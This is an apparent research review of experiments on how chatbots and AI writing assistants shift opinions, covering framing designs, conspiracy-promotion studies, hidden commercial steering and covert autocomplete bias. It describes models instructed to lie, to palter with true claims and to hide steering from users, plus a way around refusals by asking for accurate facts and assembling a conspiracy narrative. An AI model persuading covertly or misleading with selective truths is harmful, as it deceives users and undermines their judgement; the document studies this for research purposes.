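| Selection | 6.5 | 0.26 | 116 | 464 |
| Wording | 3.5 | 0.14 | 400 | 1,600 |
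| Interaction | 1 | 0.04 | 19,600 | 78,400 |

Detecting the interaction would require more participants than the number of responses Hackenburg and colleagues collected. A study with 1,600 people could estimate it with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so finding no significant interaction would be weak evidence that wording works equally well with any set of facts.

Little earlier research helps predict the size of a wording effect. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman point out that almost no political science research on framing has tested equivalence framing on actual problems and possible solutions.

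### What the design leaves mixed together

The selection effect still combines emphasis with information. Readers of the one-sided text learn three extra facts in favour of the measure and never learn that bus routes would close. To separate the two, researchers could show everyone all nine facts in a plain list before the text. If the one-sided text still raises support, emphasis is the more likely cause, because everyone has seen the same facts. If the effect disappears, it probably came from missing facts. The researchers would also need to check that people had read and remembered the list.

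Wording can convey information too. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. If a text calls a tax of $140 a year "modest", a reader may reasonably infer that similar measures usually cost more. Researchers can test for this inference by asking readers how the cost compares with that of other transport measures.

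The same design can test false claims. The researchers could add a second version of each text in which one fact is false, such as a bus every 5 minutes instead of every 8, making eight texts in all. This is a more precise test than telling a model to fabricate, because the researchers know which claim is false and nothing else changes. They would have to correct the claim before participants left.

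The design is harder to carry out with a live chatbot. Researchers can give the model a set of facts and tell it how to word them, but users will ask about things outside the set. In every group, the model then has to reply that it has no information on that point. Even so, someone who asks only about waiting times may never hear about the tax, so researchers should count the facts that each person received. If they need tighter control, they can let participants choose questions from a menu and give them answers written in advance, though this is less like an ordinary conversation.

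### Changing beliefs or changing their weight

As in the Klan rally experiment, a frame may change how much weight people give to what they already believe. A common way to describe this is to treat an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations:

opinion = sum of (weight × value)

The value is how good or bad a consideration makes the proposal seem, and the weight is how much it counts. Suppose a voter gives faster buses a value of +6 and the extra tax a value of −4, and weights them equally. Their opinion of the proposal is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1. A text that makes waiting times seem more important might change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which raises the opinion to 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = +3. A text that convinces the voter that the buses would be much faster than they had thought could instead raise the value of faster buses from +6 to +10, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = +3. Researchers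 therefore can't distinguish between the two effects from the opinion question alone.

Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, measured how much weight people gave to different considerations separately from what they believed. Danish students read one of two newspaper stories about a bill to cut welfare benefits after six months. One story presented the bill as a way to get people into jobs, and the other presented it as a cause of poverty. Both gave the same basic information and mentioned both sides' positions. A third group read an unrelated story.

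Slothuus measured weight by asking how important various considerations were, such as giving people an incentive to work. He measured belief by asking why people receive welfare. Some explanations blamed the recipients, for example for lacking moral standards, and others blamed circumstances such as bad luck. The table gives average answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Jobs story | Poverty story |
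|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Importance of an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Importance of nobody living in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Importance of limiting the cost | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Belief that recipients are responsible | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Belief that circumstances are responsible | 0.51 | 0.53 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Support in the control group was 0.44, so the stories moved opinion in opposite directions. When Slothuus took the importance and belief ratings into account, the effect of the story on support fell from 0.19 to 0.11, so the ratings accounted for roughly two-fifths of the effect. The rest came about in some other way, or the questions measured importance and belief too crudely to capture it.

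*News framing and public opinion* (2012), an experiment with 1,537 people, also found that a news frame worked through both weight and belief, with belief more prominent.

In Slothuus's experiment, the change in belief may have been ordinary persuasion. The jobs story quoted a minister who said that some people flatly refuse to work. The poverty story quoted a social services leader who said that most recipients are motivated but lack the skills employers want. The two quotes make different claims about why people are on welfare, which was the subject of the belief questions. With a fixed fact pool, the stories could not have differed in this way.

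Participants also gave their ratings after reading the stories, and Slothuus randomly assigned only the stories. Someone persuaded by the jobs story might have justified their new opinion by rating work incentives as important. A stronger test would remove one possible cause of the opinion change. For example, researchers could give everyone the same facts and confirm that their factual beliefs match. If the text still changed opinions, those beliefs couldn't be the reason.

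For the bus measure, factual questions about waiting times, cost and route closures would measure what participants believe. To show how much weight they give each consideration, participants could divide 100 points among shorter waits, cost and the others. This forces them to make trade-offs, whereas people in Slothuus's survey could call every consideration important, and nearly everyone said avoiding poverty was. If slanted wording moves points from cost to shorter waits without changing the factual answers, it probably worked by changing weights.

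Researchers disagree about whether a change in belief should count as a framing effect. Thomas Nelson, who led the Klan rally study, and his colleagues have argued that the term should be reserved for messages that restructure existing information without adding to it. Slothuus counts any effect of a frame on opinion and treats the explanation as something to investigate. Slothuus's definition is more practical for chatbot studies, since researchers can control what a text says but not how each reader responds to it. They should still report changes in weight and belief separately, so that readers can apply either definition.

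### When a shift is objectionable

The size of a shift in opinion doesn't show whether the shift is harmful. A person who turns against the bus measure after learning from a chatbot that it would close their route has better grounds for their opinion than before. A shift caused by framing need not reflect poor judgement either. Druckman (2001) reviewed the evidence on framing and concluded that, apart from some isolated cases, people use frames competently and with good reasoning.

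*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a chatbot's influence with that of deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then poll them again. The change in opinion is meant to show how the public's views would change if people had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. People who disagree about tax policy might still accept this as a fair way to form an opinion about it.

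Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine were about American political issues such as taxes, climate and voting rules, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed one of 12 topics covered by the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* shows that the only hidden instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Any slant would therefore have been latent in the model or a response to what the user wrote.

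Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, both for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01). The association was not significant in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that discussing the issue caused the association. But the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, a third as many as the discussion group, so a real association would have been harder to detect there. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing.

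Deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is not a significant change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear.

They also found no reliable differences in how the six models affected opinion. This doesn't show the models were neutral, because all six could have leaned the same way.

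### The case against this yardstick

A model can match the results of deliberation without influencing people by legitimate means. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because it relies on a fair process for forming opinions, but they compare how far opinions moved. A chatbot that used paltering (misleading people with true statements) to push them in the same direction as a deliberative poll would do well on the benchmark. They acknowledge that models may change minds in very different ways from deliberation and advise against training models to match the benchmark.

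A correlation can also hide a consistent slant. Suppose deliberation raises support for one proposal by 1 point, leaves another unchanged and lowers a third by 1 point. If a chatbot shifts the same three by 2, 1 and 0 points, its effects correlate perfectly with those of deliberation, yet it leaves support for every proposal a point higher than deliberation does. Researchers should therefore report the average difference between the two sets of shifts as well as the correlation.

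Deliberative polls also involve framing. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can make that choice from a neutral position. If the materials and the models are slanted the same way, the benchmark will score the models higher for it. A chatbot might also give people an important fact that the organisers had missed, and score lower because it moved opinion in a different direction from the poll.

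The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out many questions on issues such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. This excludes some of the issues where a chatbot's influence might worry people most. All the data are American, too, and people with other political traditions may not accept this kind of deliberation as the standard.

A study of a single issue can run its own small deliberation instead of relying on old polls. For the bus measure, a separate group could read all nine facts, hear the best case from each side and discuss the measure before giving their opinions. If their average support were 52, readers of the one-sided, slanted text would be 8 points above that figure, and readers of the balanced, neutral text would be 2 points below it. Supporters and opponents might still dispute the choice of facts, so the researchers should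 invite both to propose some and publish the final list before collecting any data.

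## Testing conspiracy narratives built from accurate claims

People can disagree about whether a shift in opinion on a bus tax does any harm. Harm is easier to judge with conspiracy theories because most of them are false. If a text made of true statements leaves readers more confident in a false theory, it has misled them, whatever their politics. Researchers can measure this by asking readers how likely the theory is to be true.

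### How true claims can support a false theory

In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise called Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. People from business, government and public health rehearsed their response to a fictional coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people. The first known cases of Covid-19 were identified in December, and some people concluded that the organisers had known about the virus in advance.

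Event 201, a pandemic exercise involving a fictional coronavirus, did not predict Covid-19. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) gives the missing context. Coronaviruses had already caused outbreaks of SARS and MERS, and scientists had warned that they could cause a pandemic, so a coronavirus was a sensible choice for the exercise. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had run an exercise with a different fictional virus the year before, and no similar outbreak had followed earlier exercises. The centre's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) adds that the organisers had said the scenario was not a prediction, and that the assumptions used to model the fictional virus did not match the real one.

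Someone promoting the theory could leave all this out and still say nothing false. A fact-checker could confirm the date, the partners, the type of virus and the death toll. The only false part is the link between the exercise and the outbreak, which readers infer when they see the two together.

The missing context matters because it changes how surprising the coincidence seems. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this can make:

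odds of a plot after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was a plot ÷ chance of the evidence if there wasn't)

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 1% chance of a plot, which is odds of 1 to 99. They assume that plotters would certainly hold such an exercise, and that without a plot, one would come shortly before a pandemic only one time in 100. The evidence then multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the chance of a plot to about 50%. A second reader also starts at 1% but knows that organisations hold these exercises regularly, so they would expect a recent one before any pandemic. For them, the evidence multiplies the odds by about 1, and the chance of a plot stays near 1%. Both readers reason correctly from what they know, but the first doesn't know that the exercises are regular.

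Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues (2020), in *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory*, compared the links between claims in a false conspiracy theory with those in a real plot. They used software to extract people, places, things and the relationships between them from 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate, a false theory that accused Democratic politicians of child trafficking. They did the same with 385 news reports on Bridgegate, a real plot in which associates of New Jersey's governor caused traffic jams in the town of a mayor who had refused to endorse him. The false theory joined areas of life that had no known connection, while the real plot stayed within New Jersey politics. One case of each kind can't establish a general rule, but the comparison suggests that anyone checking a conspiracy narrative should examine the links between claims as well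 as the claims themselves.

Accurate news often ends up supporting misleading stories. In *Misinformation is not about Bad Facts*, Lee, Booth and colleagues (2024) found that far-right and fringe groups online advanced their narratives with factually correct articles from established news outlets, chosen from a narrow range of topics. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues studied a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users. They found that mainstream articles especially popular with people who also shared fake news were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain narratives found in false stories. This is what one would expect if people were using true reports to make false stories more credible, though sharing patterns can't show why anyone shared an article.

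The effect may be large. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a study by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, who estimated that unflagged content that encouraged vaccine scepticism had 46 times the impact of misinformation flagged by fact-checkers. This figure compares total impact, which depends on both how many people saw the content and how persuasive it was.

### Finding people who were unsure

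Costello and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Their first three experiments involved 2,724 Americans and GPT-4o. The first used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to persuade people using only accurate arguments.

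Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, described it, and gave their reasons for believing and doubting it. A language model screened the answers and prompted people to try again if they had described a theory they firmly accepted or rejected. Participants then rated their confidence in the theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants could send it up to ten messages.

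If the researchers had instead tried to convince sceptics and dissuade believers, the two groups would have differed in much more than what the chatbot told them. Believers might trust official sources less, for example, and so respond differently to any argument. Participants who start near the middle can also move in either direction. But the results apply only to people who are unsure, and don't show that a chatbot could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory.

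Leaving out everyone with a strong opinion also lowers the SD, which makes the effects look very large when measured in SDs. The researchers convert the first experiment's 13.6-point rise to 1.19 SD, but it would be 0.45 SD in a sample with an SD of 30 points. Comparisons with other studies are therefore safer in points.

Costello and colleagues also had their fact-checking model rate the theories. It scored 91% of them below 40 out of 100, the threshold for calling a claim false. It rated 2% as true and the rest in between. So a few participants may have become more accurate when the chatbot argued for their theory.

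### How far belief moved

The table shows the average change in belief, the average veracity score of the model's claims and the share of claims that were false. The scores cover only substantive claims relevant to the theory.

| | Safeguards removed | Standard model | Accurate arguments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
| Belief when the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
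| Belief when it argued against | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Veracity when it argued for | 65.0 | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Veracity when it argued against | 77.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims when it argued for | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when it argued against | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

When the model was free to lie, it raised belief in a conspiracy theory by arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief by arguing against it. In the first experiment the two effects differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 4.0. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to persuade people of the theory in 97% of conversations.

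These are before-and-after changes, measured without a control group. In the first experiment, the two versions of the chatbot left people about 26 points apart (13.6 + 12.1), but how much of that gap came from each version is uncertain. If people's belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, one version raised it by 11.6 points and the other lowered it by 14.1, making the two effects less equal than the raw changes.

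Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked with a chatbot about something unrelated. This is reasonable, but participants in the best-known of those experiments already believed a conspiracy theory. People who are unsure may change their answers more easily.

The averages also don't show how often people moved a long way. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But the scale probably explains part of the difference, because the average starting point was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 70, for example, could drop by 40 points but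 couldn't gain 40.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. The chatbot had a large positive effect on the posts when it argued against a theory, but little effect when it argued for one. A chatbot can therefore make people more confident in a theory without greatly changing what they would tell others about it.

### What the truth instruction achieved

The third experiment comes closest to testing truthful framing. Telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6, while the fall in belief stayed about the same. The two experiments recruited separate samples, so participants were not randomly assigned to the truthful model. But the difference of about 7 points is well beyond sampling error, and the similar falls in belief suggest that the samples were comparable.

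One reason for the drop is that the model argued for the theories less often. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only these three experiments, Costello and colleagues report that the truthful model failed to advocate in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When they read these 60 conversations, they found that the model had often begun by supporting the theory and then turned against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in this group. (A language model did the initial sorting. In tests it agreed with people 84% of the time, so the 15% is approximate.)

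The earlier version also says that the truth instruction weakened the effect when the model did advocate, making the rise 67% smaller than with the standard model. That would be a rise of about 4 points, which doesn't fit the other figures. The overall rise was 4.8 points in that version, and it averages the conversations with and without advocacy:

4.8 = 0.854 × rise with advocacy + 0.146 × (−14.4)

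Solving this gives a rise of about 8.1 points. A separate analysis in the same version, limited to theories that the model argued both for and against, suggests a similar figure. The rise was 3.2 points smaller than the fall, which averaged about 11 points across the experiment. If the rise was about 8 points, the instruction reduced the effect of advocacy by about a third. Roughly half of the overall drop in that effect came from the model failing to argue for the theory at all.

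The instruction to be accurate works as a safeguard when it makes a model stop arguing for a false theory. But if the model can still build a case from accurate claims, the instruction removes much less of the effect than the overall average suggests. The theories the model stopped arguing for were probably those with the fewest true facts in their favour.

### Whether paltering explains the rest

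Costello and colleagues attribute the remaining rise in belief to paltering. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They infer paltering because the claims were mostly accurate and belief still rose, but other causes could produce the same result.

Some false claims remained. If they were scattered at random over conversations with about 12 substantive claims each, 0.941¹², or 48%, of the conversations would contain none, and about half would contain at least one. The real share with a false claim is probably lower, because false claims tend to cluster in certain conversations. The fact-checking model could also be wrong in either direction. For example, it might mark down an accurate claim because the claim appeared on a page debunking the theory.

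Veracity scores also depend on which claims researchers count. In the earlier version of the paper, the truthful model's average score was 90 when it argued for theories and 91 when it argued against them, and the researchers concluded that both sides were equally truthful. In the latest version, the scores are 85.6 and 89.9, a statistically significant gap. The old scores probably hid this difference because they included background remarks, which were mostly accurate whichever side the model took.

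A demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the study wants, may also have contributed, since they answered the same question before and after the chatbot argued openly for one side. This possibility and the lack of a control group cast more doubt on an effect of 4.6 points than on one of 13.6.

In the earlier version, Costello and colleagues divided the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory into quarters by average accuracy. In the most accurate quarter, belief rose by 13.4 points with safeguards removed, 9.7 with the standard model and 8.2 with the truthful one. Large rises therefore did not depend on a high share of false claims.

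But accuracy varied by topic rather than being randomly assigned, because some theories have more truth behind them than others. A model can cite many real cover-ups when arguing that a government agency hid a mistake, but it has very little to cite when arguing that the Earth is flat. The first theory would be easier both to argue for accurately and to believe, even if accuracy itself didn't persuade anyone. Participants also influenced accuracy, since someone who asks for sources may get more careful answers than someone who already agrees.

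The quarters are also relative to each experiment. Average accuracy in the first experiment was so low that even its most accurate quarter could contain many false claims. These results come from the older scores, which also counted background remarks. They make it less likely that falsehood explains the whole effect, but they don't measure the effect of true claims alone.

### How people rated the chatbot, and what a correction did

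Participants didn't see the chatbot as more biased when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. On a scale from −2 (extremely unbiased) to 2 (extremely biased), the average rating in the first experiment was 0.14 when it argued for the theory and 0.19 when it argued against it. The difference was not significant in that experiment or the second. Both versions were told to argue for one side, so participants weren't necessarily wrong to rate them as similarly biased. But this means perceived bias would not have warned them which version was misleading.

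On other questions, people preferred the chatbot that promoted the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They also found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among people who heard the case for the theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). This may be because people had chosen theories they half believed, so a chatbot that argued against those theories was also questioning their judgement.

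One group had heard the case for a theory. After the final ratings, the researchers told everyone in that group that the AI might have misled them. A second chatbot then read the transcript and corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start.

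It is reassuring that people could change their minds back, but the correction they received was close to ideal. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had full information about what the first one had said. Participants also had to confirm that they understood some of the earlier statements were false, which made it fairly clear what answer the researchers expected next. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get a vaguer correction much later, or none.

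Correcting false claims is also poorly suited to paltering. In the Event 201 example there would be no false claim to retract, so the second chatbot would have to explain how common such exercises are and why the organisers chose a coronavirus. Belief fell after the correction in the third experiment as well, but the design can't separate the effect of the added context from the effect of being told that the AI had been misleading.

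Because the researchers corrected everyone straight away, nobody knows how long the induced beliefs would have lasted. In the earlier study of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, people's belief fell by an average of 20%, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that they were still nearly as sceptical two months later. Induced beliefs may not last as long, because someone who has just come to believe a theory may be more likely to hear their new view challenged than someone who has given one up.

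Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that research measuring short-term changes in attitude overlooks how people see the chatbot they are talking to. In transcripts from the DebunkBot study, some participants resisted because they thought the chatbot was naive and too quick to trust official sources. A chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory wouldn't face that objection, which might help explain its better ratings. Researchers could test this by asking people before the conversation what they think the chatbot knows and whose interests it serves.

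### Newer models

Because GPT-4o is now an old model, Costello and colleagues added a fourth experiment, with another 1,272 people, on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. Across the models they tested, they found no consistent evidence that arguing for the truth was more persuasive than arguing for a conspiracy theory, so the ability to promote false theories is not limited to GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, which shows that a capable model can have safeguards that work against this kind of request.

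The newer models were allowed to lie, however, so the experiment doesn't show what they could do with accurate claims alone. A more capable model might produce more true facts that seem to support a false theory, or it might drop the theory more readily when told to be accurate. GPT-5.2's refusals don't show this either, because the request openly asked for a conspiracy theory. Someone could instead ask for a list of accurate facts about a pandemic exercise and arrange them into a conspiracy narrative themselves.

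Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers from Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon have shown that chatbots can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. At that stage little established evidence is available to cite, which also makes it a good time to spread a theory using a few suggestive facts.

### A more direct test

A cleaner experiment would control which facts people read instead of telling a model to be truthful. Researchers could invent a town where the water company holds an emergency drill a month before its supply becomes contaminated. One group would read six facts that make the drill look suspicious, plus two irrelevant facts to keep the length equal to the second group's text. The second group would read the same six facts, plus the facts that the company holds a drill every spring and that none of the earlier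 drills came before an accident. A third group would read only that the contamination had happened.

Everyone would then rate how likely it is that the company knew in advance, and estimate how often it holds drills. Every statement is true within the story, so false statements can't explain a difference between the groups. If the first group is more suspicious than the second and thinks drills are rarer, missing context is the likely reason. To test the effect of placing facts side by side, the researchers could give a fourth group the first group's text with the drill and the contamination several sentences apart.

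An invented town also lets researchers ask participants again after a few weeks and explain the study then, because a false belief about a fictional water company does little damage. Leaving people with a false belief about a real pandemic for a month would be hard to justify. An invented town is less realistic, though, because nobody has existing views about it or hears about it from friends.

Such a study would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 4.6 points, the size found in the third experiment. The published effect size of 0.38 SD implies only about 110 per group, because it divides the rise by the narrow spread of opinions before the conversation. The 95% interval around the rise, from 2.5 to 6.6 points, implies that the changes in people's opinions had an SD of about 21 points, which makes the effect 0.22 SD.

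## Measuring whether people notice, and why many do not

A reader who comes to suspect the water company may know that the text was one-sided or may take it for a fair summary, and researchers who ask only about the company can't tell which. This matters because only readers who notice the slant have reason to look for the other side or stop using the chatbot.

### Three things people can miss

People can fail to notice that a text is slanted, that someone is trying to persuade them, or that their own opinion has moved. Someone who reads a campaign leaflet knows that it is slanted and meant to persuade, but may wrongly believe that it had no effect on them. Someone who talks with a chatbot that has a latent slant would be right to say that nobody was trying to persuade them, even though the answers leaned one way. A study therefore needs a separate question about each. For the bus measure,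 the questions might be:

| What people may miss | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | Did the chatbot's answers favour one side of the debate about the bus measure? | Favoured supporters, favoured opponents, favoured neither, not sure |
| Persuasion | Do you think someone set up the chatbot to change users' opinions? | No, not sure, yes (about what, and in which direction?) |
| Own change | How does your opinion of the measure compare with your opinion before the conversation? | More favourable, less favourable, the same |

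The question about slant should ask which way the model leaned. Fisher and colleagues asked only whether their models "were biased in any way", with four answers from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", so someone who talked with the conservative model and thought it was too liberal would count as having detected its bias.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) addressed this problem with a follow-up question in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Their 2,012 American participants chose an e-book using a search page or a chatbot, and the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. When the chatbot was told to push the promoted books, 22% of people reported steering, and 80% of the books they named were promoted ones. When it was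 also told to hide this, the figures were 15% and 68%. So people who suspected steering could usually identify promoted books, and most of those who missed the promotion had suspected nothing.

A single question can also combine two things. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked people whether a writing assistant's suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Someone who found them reasonable but one-sided has no good answer. Agreeing with the statement also counts as not noticing the slant, so awareness looks lower than it is because some people tend to agree with any survey statement.

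Asking people how much their opinion changed is useful only alongside a measurement of the actual shift. One person's before-and-after answers are too noisy to check their impression against, so it is better to compare group averages. If support rises by 5 points more in the treated group than in the control group, but both groups report the same amount of change, the treated group has failed to notice the extra 5 points. Asking whether the chatbot *influenced* people is a different question, because someone may know that their opinion has changed but credit their own reasoning.

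### When to ask

Asking people whether a chatbot is biased suggests that it might be, so if this question comes before the final opinion question, they may discount what they read. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT's attempts to correct people's misconceptions about economics were less persuasive when people had first read a warning that its training data leaned towards the other party. A survey question is a weaker hint than a warning, but it could have the same kind of effect. The problem could be worse in a long study such as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, whose chatbot was meant to argue only when it could do so without arousing suspicion.

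The safest order is therefore to ask for participants' final opinion first, then what they think the study is about, and then about their own change, persuasion and slant, since each question reveals a little more of the study's purpose. Jakesch and colleagues asked their awareness questions after the opinion survey, and only about 14% of participants mentioned that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

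When the awareness questions come late, however, some people may already have adopted the text's view, and people tend to see a text they agree with as fair. Researchers who can afford more participants could randomly assign an extra group to answer these questions right after reading, and leave that group out of the analysis of opinions.

### Why detection needs a control group

Some people will call any chatbot biased, so ratings of a slanted chatbot need to be compared with ratings of a balanced one. If 55% of the people who talked with a slanted chatbot call it biased, and 40% of those who talked with a balanced chatbot say the same about theirs, the slant accounts for only 15 percentage points. Similarly, readers rated the neutral, one-sided article on emergency managers about 5 out of 7 for bias, but the original scored almost the same, so the score alone doesn't show that readers noticed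 the slant.

Signal detection theory offers another way to make the comparison. Psychologists use it to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". The 55% is the hit rate and the 40% is the false-alarm rate. The detection score, called *d′* ("d-prime"), is:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in SD from the middle. For example, 55% of the curve lies below 0.126 and 40% lies below −0.253, so:

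*d′* = 0.126 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.38

A score of 0 would mean people can't tell slanted answers from balanced ones. With a score of 0.38, someone who saw one of each would pick the slanted one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The score also depends on how often people call balanced answers biased. Rates of 20% and 5% differ by 15 points too, but give a *d′* of 0.80. If hardly anyone calls a balanced chatbot biased, a rise to 20% is better evidence that people can tell the difference.

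Neither figure is the share of people who noticed the slant. A simple way to estimate that share, *p*, is to assume that everyone who didn't notice answers as the control group does. Then 0.55 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.40, which makes *p* 25%. Other assumptions would give other estimates, so a study should always report both raw rates.

Fisher and colleagues report only the hit rate. Of the 188 people who talked with a slanted model, 101 (54%) called it biased. The counts of correct and incorrect answers in their appendix imply that 17 of the 111 people who talked with the neutral model (15%) also called it biased. The difference is 38 points, with a margin of error of about 10, and *d′* is about 1.1. These participants were much better at detecting slant than those in the invented example, perhaps because the researchers told the slanted models to respond as radical partisans. Some of the 17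 may have been right, since people became more favourable to the liberal-supported topics after talking with the neutral model.

Every group in the study by Salvi and colleagues saw some promotion, since even the search page and the plainest chatbot showed promoted books first. Their published figures imply that roughly one in ten people in those two groups reported steering, and these people were much worse at naming the promoted books. Some of the 22% who reported steering by the persuasive chatbot may therefore also have been guessing.

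### Autocomplete that takes a side

Some of the best evidence that people's opinions can shift without their noticing comes from writing assistants, which suggest how to continue a sentence. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, the opinions of people who had used the assistant were about 0.2 standard deviations closer to its side than those of people who wrote alone. 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side, yet only 10% of the people who shared the model's view, and 30% of those who didn't, disagreed that its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

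Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work to more political issues in two experiments with 2,582 participants in total (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that were about 24 words long and favoured testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a static list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered questions about their opinion on testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the purpose.

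The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned left or right, depending on the topic.

In the first experiment, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. In the second, they moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while the control group didn't move. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Because these people chose to accept nothing, they may differ from the control group in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people were less likely to accept suggestions they disagreed with. If that was also true here,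 the people who accepted nothing would have started further from the AI's position, which would make their shift more striking.

The suggestions had a stronger effect than the static list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the assistant works partly by leading people to write slanted views themselves. That would help explain why people miss the influence, since an argument in your own essay feels like your own. However, the two groups also differed in when they saw the arguments. People may skim a list at the start, whereas a suggestion that appears whenever they pause is hard to ignore. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the psychological mechanism. People may have adjusted their stated opinion to match what they had written, inferred their opinion from it, or simply had the AI's arguments fresh in mind.

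### How many writers noticed

Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. At most about a quarter noticed a slant, and some of them may have been unsure. The control group had no assistant to rate, so the study did not measure how often people see a slant in balanced suggestions. An extra group given balanced suggestions would have provided this false-alarm rate.

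Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments, and many of them may have been right. If a quarter of people moved two points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would still be half a point, and three-quarters would be right to deny any influence. The second experiment recorded each person's earlier opinion, so it could show whether the people who denied being influenced had moved as far as the others.

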